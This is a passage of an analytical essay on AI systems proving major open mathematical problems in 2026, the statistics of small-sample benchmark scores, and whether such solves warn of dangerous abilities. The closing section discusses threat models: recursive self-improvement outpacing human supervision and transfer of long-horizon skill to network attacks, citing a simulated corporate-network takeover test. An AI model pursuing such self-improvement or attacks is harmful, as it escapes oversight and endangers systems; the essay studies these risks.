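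Three more results came on October 26. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes them as a proof of the Kakeya conjecture about rotating needles in any number of dimensions, a disproof of a widely believed limit on the speed of algorithms, and a solution to half of another Millennium problem. The solved half is a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The other half, the "mass gap", remains open. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists said on November 10 that it was satisfied with the proof. The committee published about a million lines of Lean but not the 1,147-page prose version, which its members do not claim to understand fully.

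On November 20, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library, certified both the statement and the proof the next day. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that two separately written checkers, nanoda and con-leche, also accepted it.

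Nobody has read the whole Riemann proof. Alpöge estimates that it would fill more than 250,000 pages of prose, and he says he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. Nobody can yet vouch for it as Bloom did for the short proofs from FrontierMath Erdős, so confidence in it rests on the checkers. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, still put the chance that it is correct at 98 or 99%, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

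### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes result is the best one to examine closely, because OpenAI disclosed an unusual amount about how it got there. The equations describe the motion of a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's resistance to flow) and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means that the fluid does not compress.

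Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with its speed growing without limit in finite time. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official problem description for the Clay Institute. It lists four alternatives, and proving any one solves the problem.

| Alternative | The fluid | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fills all of space | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
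| B | Repeats the same pattern in every direction | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| C | Fills all of space | Smooth | Some smooth flow breaks down |
| D | Repeats the same pattern in every direction | Smooth | Some smooth flow breaks down |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D of the official problem description. In its example, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches, and the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

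A flow that breaks down is easy to invent, and the first equation then gives the force that would produce it. Usually that force also becomes infinite, which makes the example worthless. In OpenAI's vortex, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all grow without limit, but they cancel precisely enough that the remaining force stays smooth.

A and C could both be true, even though C is often described as the negative answer to A, because A covers only flows with no external force. OpenAI's example cannot refute A, since its fluid would stay at rest forever without the force. A breakdown without any force would refute A and prove C. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, claimed such a breakdown in a 79-page paper on November 20. As of late November, they had not released a file of numerical data needed for a key step, so outsiders could not fully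 check the claim.

The Clay Institute announced on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be unhurried. Under its rules, a solution must be in print for two years and generally accepted by mathematicians before the institute considers awarding a prize. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

### How the agents found the proof

OpenAI began working on the Millennium problems on September 1, after hearing rumours that somebody had resolved two of them. It gave all six that were officially open, and a few other problems, to groups of AI agents running a new internal model. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

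For Navier–Stokes, some groups received alternatives A and B, and others received C and D. Nearly 100 agents worked on an easier question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. After about 50 hours, they found a breakdown without outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

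The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. By then the agents had exchanged 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes and written about 130 billion tokens.

### A statement that the solver did not write

OpenAI's use of the existing statement in Formal Conjectures matters because small omissions from a formal statement can make the Navier–Stokes problem trivial. For example, a fluid that fills all of space could move in one direction at speed 1/(1 − t) everywhere. The speed is 1 at time 0 and grows without limit as t approaches 1. A pressure that falls steadily along the direction of motion supplies the acceleration, so this flow satisfies both equations with no outside force. Fefferman's conditions exclude it because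 its total energy is infinite. If the formal statement left out the energy condition and required only a smooth flow with a breakdown, this flow would count as a solution.

A solver who uses a statement that other people have already published can't shape it to fit the proof, and readers have much less to check. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib already stated it, according to Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann*. Mathlib's version takes two lines:

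```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, or s is 1, where the function is undefined and Lean has to assign it a value. A specialist can compare these two lines with a textbook and leave the other 17 million lines to the checkers. The certificate arrived within a day. The Yang–Mills committee, which had to confirm that the formalization matched the problem, took two weeks after the announcement.

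### The Lean proof and the written paper

The Lean check of Navier–Stokes supports the theorem but not necessarily the paper that OpenAI published with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds several differences. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean version needs five, so its bound is weaker. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

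They give a school-level example of how a faulty written proof can lead to a correct Lean proof. The written proof claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². The claim is true, but the expression equals (x + 1)(x − 1)². When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean, it used the right factorization without mentioning the change, so Lean accepted a correct proof while the written one was still wrong.

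Bastounis and colleagues do not claim OpenAI's paper contains an error. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean proof is enough for a test that counts solved problems, but mathematicians who want to use the paper's lemmas need referees to check them.

### The dispute over priority and private drafts

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related equations for nearly a year, using Claude and Codex. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they published a proof that solutions of the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. They built on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) explains that the method repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow, which the slower parts of the flow then amplify.

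Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and then used the same method on the full problem. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and said he received no answer. He added that he was not accusing anyone.

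OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, and says it later realized the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It recognizes their priority on the forced Euler problem, but denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before the pair released it. It also points out that its Euler result involves no outside force. OpenAI initially said it was unlikely, but not impossible, that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts, including through training. Outsiders have no evidence for this beyond the company's statement.

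Howlett reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. A leak of their ideas would explain the similarity, but the agents could also read a stored copy of the internet and may have learned the method from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, so the similarity can't settle the dispute. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that the dispute leaves researchers wondering whether they can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

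Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, the rumour was a kind of help, because it suggested that current methods could solve Millennium problems and led a company to spend heavily on problems it did not expect to solve.

### Five weaknesses of the evidence

In his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao named the four weaknesses mentioned earlier: unreported failures, undisclosed costs, human help and overlap with the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth, that nobody compares different models on the same problems.

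OpenAI was fairly open about its failures in the Navier–Stokes effort. It named the six Millennium problems as its targets and claimed to have solved only one. But it did not list all the other problems it tried, and more than half of the 300 billion tokens its agents wrote went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. The October release is harder to interpret because OpenAI chose which results to publish.

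OpenAI also gave token counts for Navier–Stokes but was vague about the cost. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, reports that the company put the cost in the millions of dollars, and ENTER.CO repeats a figure of $15 million.

Humans helped substantially in the two most famous cases. OpenAI's researchers decided which problem deserved more agents, supplied the Euler solution and passed ideas between groups. Alpöge, a number theorist with a doctorate from Princeton, chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and the analogies to explore, though he says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that nobody has published the prompts for the unit distance and Jacobian results, so readers can't tell how much the users contributed.

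The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have solved it by the 1990s. Building on published work is normal in mathematics, but failing to cite it makes a result look more original than it is. Experts who read the ten solutions that OpenAI announced in August told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without proper credit.

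The fifth weakness, which affects every case, is that these results don't show which model is better at mathematics. OpenAI used an internal model on Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge used Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, with different budgets and kinds of human guidance.

### What the results do establish

One valid proof is enough to show that AI has succeeded at least once, even if failures go unreported, costs are undisclosed and comparisons are missing. In 2026, AI systems working with people solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Few had expected this so soon. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

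Human help and earlier work affect who or what can be credited with a solution. The Riemann proof shows what Alpöge and Claude could do together, not what Claude could do if simply given the problem. It also may not show that the task was beyond unaided experts. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and had shared with other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians were still checking it in late November. If it is correct, at least one person had solved the problem independently.

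The results also show that a company can spend far more internally than a controlled test allows. Epoch AI published its best score of 3% on September 1, the day OpenAI started its first agents on the Millennium problems. At GPT-5.5's price of $30 per million output tokens, a $300 attempt buys at most 10 million tokens. OpenAI's agents wrote about 13,000 times as many on Navier–Stokes, which would have cost $3.9 million at that price. The 3% score therefore measures what GPT-6 Astra can do for $300 per problem and is a poor guide to what OpenAI could do with its own computers. OpenAI also says its internal model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference in results came from the model and how much from the extra spending.

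## What a handful of solves can show

GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, with accepted proofs for two of the 68 conjectures. With one fewer proof it would have scored 1%, and with one more, 4%. The other four systems scored 0%. They may have had no chance on any of the conjectures, or they may have had a small chance and been unlucky. How much we can infer from so few proofs depends on what we assume about the problems.

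### The range behind a score of 3%

The simplest assumption is that a system has the same chance p of solving each conjecture, and that solving one makes it neither more nor less likely to solve another. The number of solves then behaves like the number of heads in 68 tosses of a very lopsided coin. The chance of exactly s solves is

C(68, s) × p^s × (1 − p)^(68 − s),

where C(68, s) is the number of ways to choose s conjectures out of 68.

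A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that captures the true value of p in at least 95% of repeated tests. The exact interval ends at the values of p where the observed result becomes unlikely. A system would solve two or more conjectures only about 2.5% of the time if p were 0.4%, and two or fewer only 2.5% of the time if p were 10.2%. The interval for GPT-6 Astra therefore runs from about 0.4% to 10%.

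A score of zero only sets an upper limit on a system's true solve rate. If that rate is p, the chance of solving none of the 68 problems is (1 − p)^68, which falls to 2.5% when p is 5.3%. Each of the four systems that scored zero could therefore have a true solve rate of up to about 5%, which is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score.

Textbook error bars don't work for numbers this small. They use the standard error, √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the score and n the number of problems. The results page that accompanies Adamczewski and Bloom shows bars of one standard error, which for GPT-6 Astra is two percentage points either way. If a system scores zero, the formula gives an error of zero, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a system's true solve rate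 were 3%, a textbook 95% interval would miss it about 13% of the time, nearly always because the system had solved nothing and the interval had zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues also consider the exact interval slightly too wide, and prefer either a Bayesian interval or one that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends Wilson's as well. For 2 of 68, Wilson's interval runs from 0.8% to 10%, so the choice between it and the exact interval matters only at the lower end.

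The same assumption gives the chance that a capable system scores zero.

| True solve rate | Chance of solving none of 68 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 71% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 3% | 13% |
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | Less than 0.1% |

A system that can solve one in a hundred such problems would look incapable in half of all tests. Given 4,000 problems of the same difficulty, it would solve about 40.

### Two solves against none

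Suppose GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 were equally good. Together they made 136 attempts, and two succeeded. The chance that both successes would fall among GPT-6 Astra's 68 attempts is (68 × 67)/(136 × 135), or about 25%. The chance that both would fall among Claude Fable 5's is the same, so a gap this large would appear by luck about half the time. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and it gives a p-value of 0.5. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant.

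Fisher's test does not account for both systems having attempted the same conjectures. A paired test does, and it uses only the conjectures that exactly one system solved. There are two, and the same system solved both. If the systems were equally able, one of them would solve both half the time, so the p-value is again 0.5.

With 68 problems, a system needs six solves to differ significantly from one that has none. A system with a true solve rate of 3% would reach six only about 2% of the time, so the test would almost never detect that it was better than a system with no ability. The chance of detecting a real difference is called the power of a test, and it is only 69% even for a system with a true rate of 10%. To distinguish a rate of 3% from 1% with 80% power, an evaluator would need roughly 770 problems, but only 652 Erdős problems were open in August 2026.

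A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend starts by treating every possible solve rate as equally likely, then updates on the results. It gives an 88% probability that GPT-6 Astra has a higher solve rate than a system that solved nothing. The starting assumption is debatable, since nobody expected a solve rate of 90% on these problems, but 88% fairly describes evidence that is only suggestive.

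An evaluator might try to strengthen the case by comparing GPT-6 Astra with the other four systems together. If all five were equally good, there would be a 4% chance that both solves belonged to GPT-6 Astra, but that figure applies only if the evaluator had singled out GPT-6 Astra before the run. Otherwise, the evaluator should use the chance that both solves belonged to the same system, whichever it was, which is 20%.

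Adamczewski and Bloom's further attempts provide much better evidence. GPT-6 Astra tried #74 and #126 another eight times and succeeded every time, at a cost of less than $300 each. The other four systems had each tried both conjectures once, and all eight attempts failed. Changes to the agent may have helped GPT-6 Astra a little, but they are unlikely to explain such a large difference, so it is clearly the stronger system on at least these two conjectures.

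### One average for very different problems

The same repeated attempts show that the coin model is wrong. If GPT-6 Astra had a 3% chance on every conjecture, the probability of six successes in six attempts at #74 would be less than one in a billion. Its chance must be high on #74 and #126 and very low on most of the others. The 3% figure may not be right for any conjecture on the list.

This affects how to read the interval. Suppose that GPT-6 Astra always solves #74 and #126 within $300 and never solves any of the others. If Epoch AI ran the test again, the score would be 3% again, and the chance of a zero would be nil instead of 13%. The score varies less between runs when some problems are very easy and the rest very hard than when all 68 are equally likely to be solved.

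The interval of 0.4% to 10% estimates how the system would do on other problems if the 68 were a random sample from a larger collection. Bloom instead picked the problems he found hardest and most interesting, so the interval doesn't strictly apply to any actual set of problems. It is still a useful warning against reading too much into two solves.

For the same reason, similar percentages on different lists can mean very different things. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported a success rate of 1% to 2% in a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems tracked by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven. The successes were clustered on the easier problems. GPT-6 Astra's 3% is barely higher, but the list it attempted contained none of the problems Bloom considered easy.

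### What repeated attempts add

It takes many attempts to estimate precisely how likely a system is to solve a given conjecture. Six successes in six attempts at #74 imply, with 95% confidence, a chance of at least 54%. At the same confidence level, three failures in three attempts are consistent with any chance up to 71%. GPT-6 Astra tried 56 conjectures between two and five times each, so its failures on any one of them are weak evidence about its chance of solving that conjecture.

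Together, those 172 failures are more informative. If GPT-6 Astra had a 2% chance of success in each attempt, it would fail 172 times in a row only 3% of the time. But this calculation is biased, because a single success would have removed a conjecture from the group of 56. Adding back #1, #548 and #571, which GPT-6 Astra solved only with more than $300, gives four solves in 182 attempts, or 2.2%.

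Unequal numbers of attempts cause another bias. GPT-6 Astra made six attempts at #74, which it always solved, and three at #548, which it solved once. Pooling all attempts on conjectures that it tried more than once gives 14 solves in 192 attempts, or 7%, while averaging the conjectures' success rates over the list gives 5%. Neither figure is comparable with the official 3%, because these attempts had larger budgets. Adamczewski and Bloom say the numbers of attempts differ partly because they excluded attempts that technical failures ended early. This exclusion is harmless only if technical failures were equally common in promising and hopeless attempts.

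Retrying problems because a system has just solved them can exaggerate its ability. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of solving each of ten conjectures and solves one. Its chance of solving that conjecture again is still 10%, so the evaluator should estimate that chance from the repeat attempts alone. Stopping at the first success also inflates the estimate. If the system's true chance is 10% on each attempt and the evaluator divides one success by the number of attempts, the recorded rate will average 26%.

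An evaluator can avoid both problems by deciding in advance how many attempts each conjecture will get. The $220,000 that Epoch AI spent on GPT-6 Astra would have paid for ten complete runs of the test at $300 per conjecture. A model that failed all ten attempts at a conjecture could still have up to a 31% chance of solving it on each attempt, but it would be much clearer which conjectures were within reach. But ten cheap attempts can't replace one expensive attempt, and they might have missed #1, #548 and #571.

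### From one solve to many attempts

A single accepted proof, if the statement is right, shows that a system can solve a problem, but it is very weak evidence of how often the system would do so. One success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate from 2.5% to 100%, and if the number of attempts is unknown, there is no lower limit.

If a system has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

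1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a 1% chance per attempt, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one solve, and 300 attempts give 95%. A company that ran 300 attempts and announced only the one that worked could make its system look far more reliable than it is.

For a list of problems, this formula has to be applied to each problem separately, because using the average chance gives an answer that is too high. For example, two imaginary systems might each solve an average of two out of 68 conjectures per run. The first has the same small chance of solving each conjecture, while the second always solves the same two and no others.

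| Attempts at each conjecture | Conjectures solved at least once, equal chances | Conjectures solved at least once, two certain and 66 impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 18 | 2 |
| 100 | 65 | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra solved five conjectures in about three attempts each, which looks close to the first system's result, but three of the five needed more than $300. Within $300 it solved only the same two repeatedly, so more attempts at that budget would probably have added few new solves.

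Researchers who study rare behaviour in language models have the same difficulty on a larger scale. A developer may test a model on a few hundred requests for dangerous information and then release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each test request. They then took the ten highest probabilities, transformed them so that they should lie roughly on a straight line, and extended the line to predict the highest probabilities in a much larger set of requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind this method, to predict the worst case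 among untested requests.

An evaluator would like to do the same for open problems, and predict from 68 conjectures what a system could solve among thousands, but this is much harder. Jones and colleagues could usually calculate the probability of a particular answer, however small, from the model's own output in one step. Nobody can do that for a proof that takes 15 hours to find. Measuring a chance of about 1% takes at least a hundred attempts, which at $300 each would cost at least $30,000 per conjecture. The method also needs ten informative values, and GPT-6 Astra has solved only five conjectures. It works only if the new cases resemble those in the test. The conjectures from the encyclopedia of integer sequences would suit the method better, since they are cheap to attempt and there are hundreds of them.

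Larger numbers do not help if it is unclear what counts as a trial or a success, as with OpenAI's October release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the result at 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. It adds that OpenAI claims a full solution for only 63% of the 372, which lowers the figure to 6%. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) counts 127 solved problems with Lean code, or 3%. None of these is a proper solve rate, because OpenAI chose what to publish. With 4,000 trials, the random error in the 9% would be less than one percentage point, while the definition of success changes the figure by a factor of three. The choice of problems may matter even more, since Leech and colleagues cite a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement.

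### Problems that fall together

The coin model also assumes that the conjectures are independent. The clearest exceptions are the three conjectures about the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, because one proof could settle all three. A system that found that proof in each of three separate attempts would gain three solves from one idea, which is more than GPT-6 Astra's total score.

If these three conjectures were always solved or missed together, and the seven about Sidon sets were too, the list would amount to 60 independent trials instead of 68. The upper limit for a score of zero would rise only from 5.3% to 6.0%. But the list contains other families, such as the four conjectures (#571, both parts of #713, and #714) about how many links a network can have before it must contain a forbidden pattern. If shared methods reduced the whole list to 20 independent groups, the upper limit would be 17%.

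The ties seem to be weaker than this, since GPT-6 Astra proved #571 but none of the other three conjectures in that family. Still, such ties make the usual intervals too narrow, as Bowyer and colleagues found when they simulated tests whose questions came in related groups. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals at every size they tried.

### How early such a test can warn

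A system's score on very hard problems can stay at zero for a long time as the system improves, then rise quickly. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. The system improves in equal steps, and its chance of solving a problem follows an S-shaped curve based on its ability minus the problem's difficulty. One list has 68 hard problems of equal difficulty, and the other has easier ones.

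| Step | Expected solves on the hard list | Chance of a zero on the hard list | Solve rate on the easier list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 98% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 85% | 12% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 29% | 50% |
| 4 | 8 | Less than 0.1% | 88% |
| 5 | 34 | Almost none | 98% |

At each of the first two steps, the system would most likely solve none of the problems on the hard list, although its chance of solving each one rises about sevenfold between them. Between the third and fourth steps, the score rises from about one solve to eight. Someone who waited for a clear signal from the hard list would get it one step before the system could solve half of the problems. The score on the easier list rises earlier, but it is almost at its maximum by the time the hard list becomes informative.

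Scores would rise more gradually on a list with a wide range of difficulty, and Bloom's list may be like that, since he set no upper limit on difficulty. Even so, people and AI systems had settled a quarter of its problems within two months of the first results, so four scores of zero in September were a poor guide to October's scores.

An evaluator also can't tell from a score of zero whether a system is at the first step or the second. Finding out requires measurements that change before the system solves its first hard problem.

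### Signals that move earlier

Easier problems are the most practical option. Testing a system on 100 sequence conjectures at up to $200 each costs at most $20,000, about the same as one run of FrontierMath Erdős. Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of them, which gives an interval of 34% to 54% for its solve rate. The sample is large enough to distinguish it from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 29 (p ≈ 0.04), but not from GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 43. Adamczewski notes that the two newest models led the previous generation by only a few points and concludes that they were not a qualitative jump. Some of the solves are false because the conjectures were misstated, but he argues that these are unlikely to strongly favour one model.

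It is unclear whether solving more of the easier problems predicts solving harder ones. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well on the sequences and equally badly on Bloom's list, so comparing them doesn't settle this. An evaluator would need scores on both lists from several generations of models. Epoch AI reports that the first of its Open Problems solved by AI was in the lowest of the four tiers, which is a little evidence on the question.

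Easy open problems may run out. In late November 2026, a French student launched Left to Solve, a website where volunteers let their AI agents work on open problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* says that many of the reported solutions are to sequence conjectures, and that some are valid proofs of wrongly stated problems. If the easy problems do run out, evaluators will need new conjectures of similar difficulty.

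The cost of each solve is another early sign of progress. GPT-6 Astra solved #74 in every attempt, so its success rate on that problem cannot rise, but the cost ranged from $47 to $271. A later model that always solved #74 for $20 would be a noticeable improvement, even though its score would be the same. The ten solves of #74 and #126 also show how much the score depends on the budget.

| Budget per attempt | #74 solved within budget | #126 solved within budget | Expected solves of the two |
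|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.3 |
| $200 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 1.2 |
| $300 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |

With a budget of $100, GPT-6 Astra would probably have scored zero like the other systems. These figures are approximate, because a system told it has less money may work differently. An evaluator could also run a new system at several budgets to track how the cost of its first solves falls.

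Partial results can provide a signal even on unsolved problems. Problem #1 concerns sets of numbers whose selections all have different sums. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, which has a smaller maximum. For a set of n numbers, the relevant measure is the ratio of the largest number to 2^n, which here falls from 8/16 to 7/16. Doubling every number and adding a 1 gives {1, 6, 10, 12, 14}, which works for five numbers with the same ratio, so an improvement at one size carries over to all larger sizes. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the best published ratio before 2026 was about 0.22. An evaluator could have asked for a ratio below 0.21, then 0.2, then 0.1, and given credit for each step.

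Such steps need to be chosen carefully. A long computer search might lower the ratio from 0.22 to 0.21 without bringing anyone closer to GPT-6 Astra's result that the ratio can be arbitrarily small. Special cases can have the same weakness, as with the easier variant of #138 that AlphaProof Nexus proved. Counting the lemmas a system proved in an unfinished attempt is even worse, because the unproved lemma may contain all the difficulty. Partial results are most useful when specialists decide before the run which ones would count as real progress.

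### A rule for reporting results

An evaluator could avoid most of these errors with the following rule.

1. Before the run, publish the list of conjectures, the budget, and the number of attempts, which should be the same for every conjecture.
2. Report the number of solves with a Wilson or exact interval, and say which conjectures are related.
3. Give the result and cost of every attempt on every conjecture, including failures and attempts that ended for technical reasons.
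4. Report extra attempts separately. If a success prompted them, leave that success out of the estimated chance.
5. Report a zero as an upper limit at a stated budget.
6. Run the same system on an easier list, and at more than one budget.

In the September run, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 conjectures, with one attempt at each and a budget of $300 per attempt. If the conjectures are treated as a random sample of independent problems, the exact 95% interval for its solve rate is 0.4% to 10%. It solved both again in all eight further attempts, each for less than $300. The other four systems solved none. Under the same assumptions, each could still have a solve rate of up to 5% at that budget, and the result sets no limit on what they could do with more.

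## Whether a solved problem warns of dangerous abilities

GPT-6 Astra's disproof of #74 is harmless in itself, since nobody can use a theorem about colouring to attack anything. A solved problem can be a warning only because the system that solved it may also have dangerous abilities.

1. An AI system has solved an open problem.
2. It can therefore reason better than the experts who failed to solve it.
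3. It can therefore also outdo experts at AI research, or at breaking into computer systems.
4. A dangerous ability is therefore near, but has not arrived yet.

AI research is on the list because systems that build their own successors might improve faster than people can supervise them. This is called recursive self-improvement.

After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" (quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything with a definite test of success, including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has enriched uranium to 15%, which is too little for a weapon but suggests that the same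 equipment could enrich it further.

He also points out that people had named this problem in advance, which, like Bloom's fixed list, guards against choosing the signal in hindsight. But a signal named in advance could still appear after the danger does.

### From a solve to reasoning beyond experts

In 1996 a program called EQP proved that three particular equations are enough to derive all the usual laws of "and", "or" and "not", a question that had been open since the 1930s. Liu classes the proof as a brute-force search, in which the computer worked faster than people but contributed no new ideas. EQP had completed a task beyond expert level, but it could only manipulate equations, so nobody had reason to fear it.

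How much a solve reveals about dangerous abilities therefore depends on the kind of system that produced it. A solve by AlphaProof, which specializes in Lean proofs, would be little evidence of hacking ability. The five systems in FrontierMath Erdős are general models that also write software and run commands, so a user can give the same model other kinds of tasks. They also could not have memorized a published solution, because nobody knew one when their training data ended.

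AI systems that solve open problems may still have relied heavily on other people's ideas. Epoch AI judged in July 2026 that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had consisted of applying known techniques. This is a reason to doubt that the systems can invent new theories, but it does little to rule out danger, because an attacker can do great damage with known techniques.

### From mathematics to hacking and AI research

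Hard proofs and serious cyberattacks both require long stretches of work without help. GPT-6 Astra spent 41 hours on its proof of #571 and 84 hours on one of its disproofs of #1. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests models on a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and ends with control of a whole corporate network. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In both tasks, the system has to keep track of a plan, notice when part of it has failed and try something else.

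Scores on different tests also tend to rise together. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra had a higher cyber rating than GPT-5.6 Sol and solved two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. But newer models are better at most things, and any two abilities that improve over time will appear to be linked. A fairer test would compare models of the same age to see whether those better at mathematics are also better at hacking. FrontierMath Erdős can't be used for this comparison while most models score zero. The inference from mathematics to hacking is also weaker than the inference from the benchmark's scores to general mathematical ability, which Epoch AI expects to hold at least somewhat but warns is "not airtight".

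A common objection is that mathematics gives exact feedback, which most dangerous work lacks. This is a much stronger objection for some kinds of work than for others.

| Task | How the system learns whether it succeeded | Cost of a failed try |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Lean accepts or rejects the proof | Computing time |
| Finding a flaw in a copy of some software | The attack works or it doesn't | Computing time |
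| Attacking a defended network | The attack works or it doesn't | Defenders may notice and shut the attacker out |
| Making AI training code faster | A clock | Computing time |
| Choosing a direction for AI research | Results months later, often ambiguous | Months of work |
| Developing a biological weapon | Laboratory experiments | Materials, time and the risk of discovery |

Finding software flaws looks much like proving theorems, because the system can fail many times in private and needs to succeed only once. Attacking a live network is different, since one careless step can end the attempt. In AI research, much of the engineering closely resembles proving theorems, but choosing what to work on does not.

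Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out which lemmas he needs than to prove them. Someone who gives a system one of the 68 conjectures has already decided what it should prove. This gap matters less for cyberattacks, where a hacker usually has a target already, than for AI research, where somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running. Even there, a system that only solves the problems people give it could speed up the work considerably.

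A mathematical result in cryptography could directly enable harm. Much of the encryption that protects payments and messages depends on nobody knowing a fast way to factor very large numbers. Anyone who found one could start breaking that encryption almost at once, so solving this problem would itself be the dangerous ability and would leave no time to prepare. The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won't Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer* reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he has "specific information" about major but innocuous cryptographic breakthroughs inside AI companies, and that he takes rumours of dangerous ones seriously. Neither he nor the companies have published evidence that would let outsiders check this. None of the 68 conjectures involves finding a way to break a code.

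### The order of events in 2026

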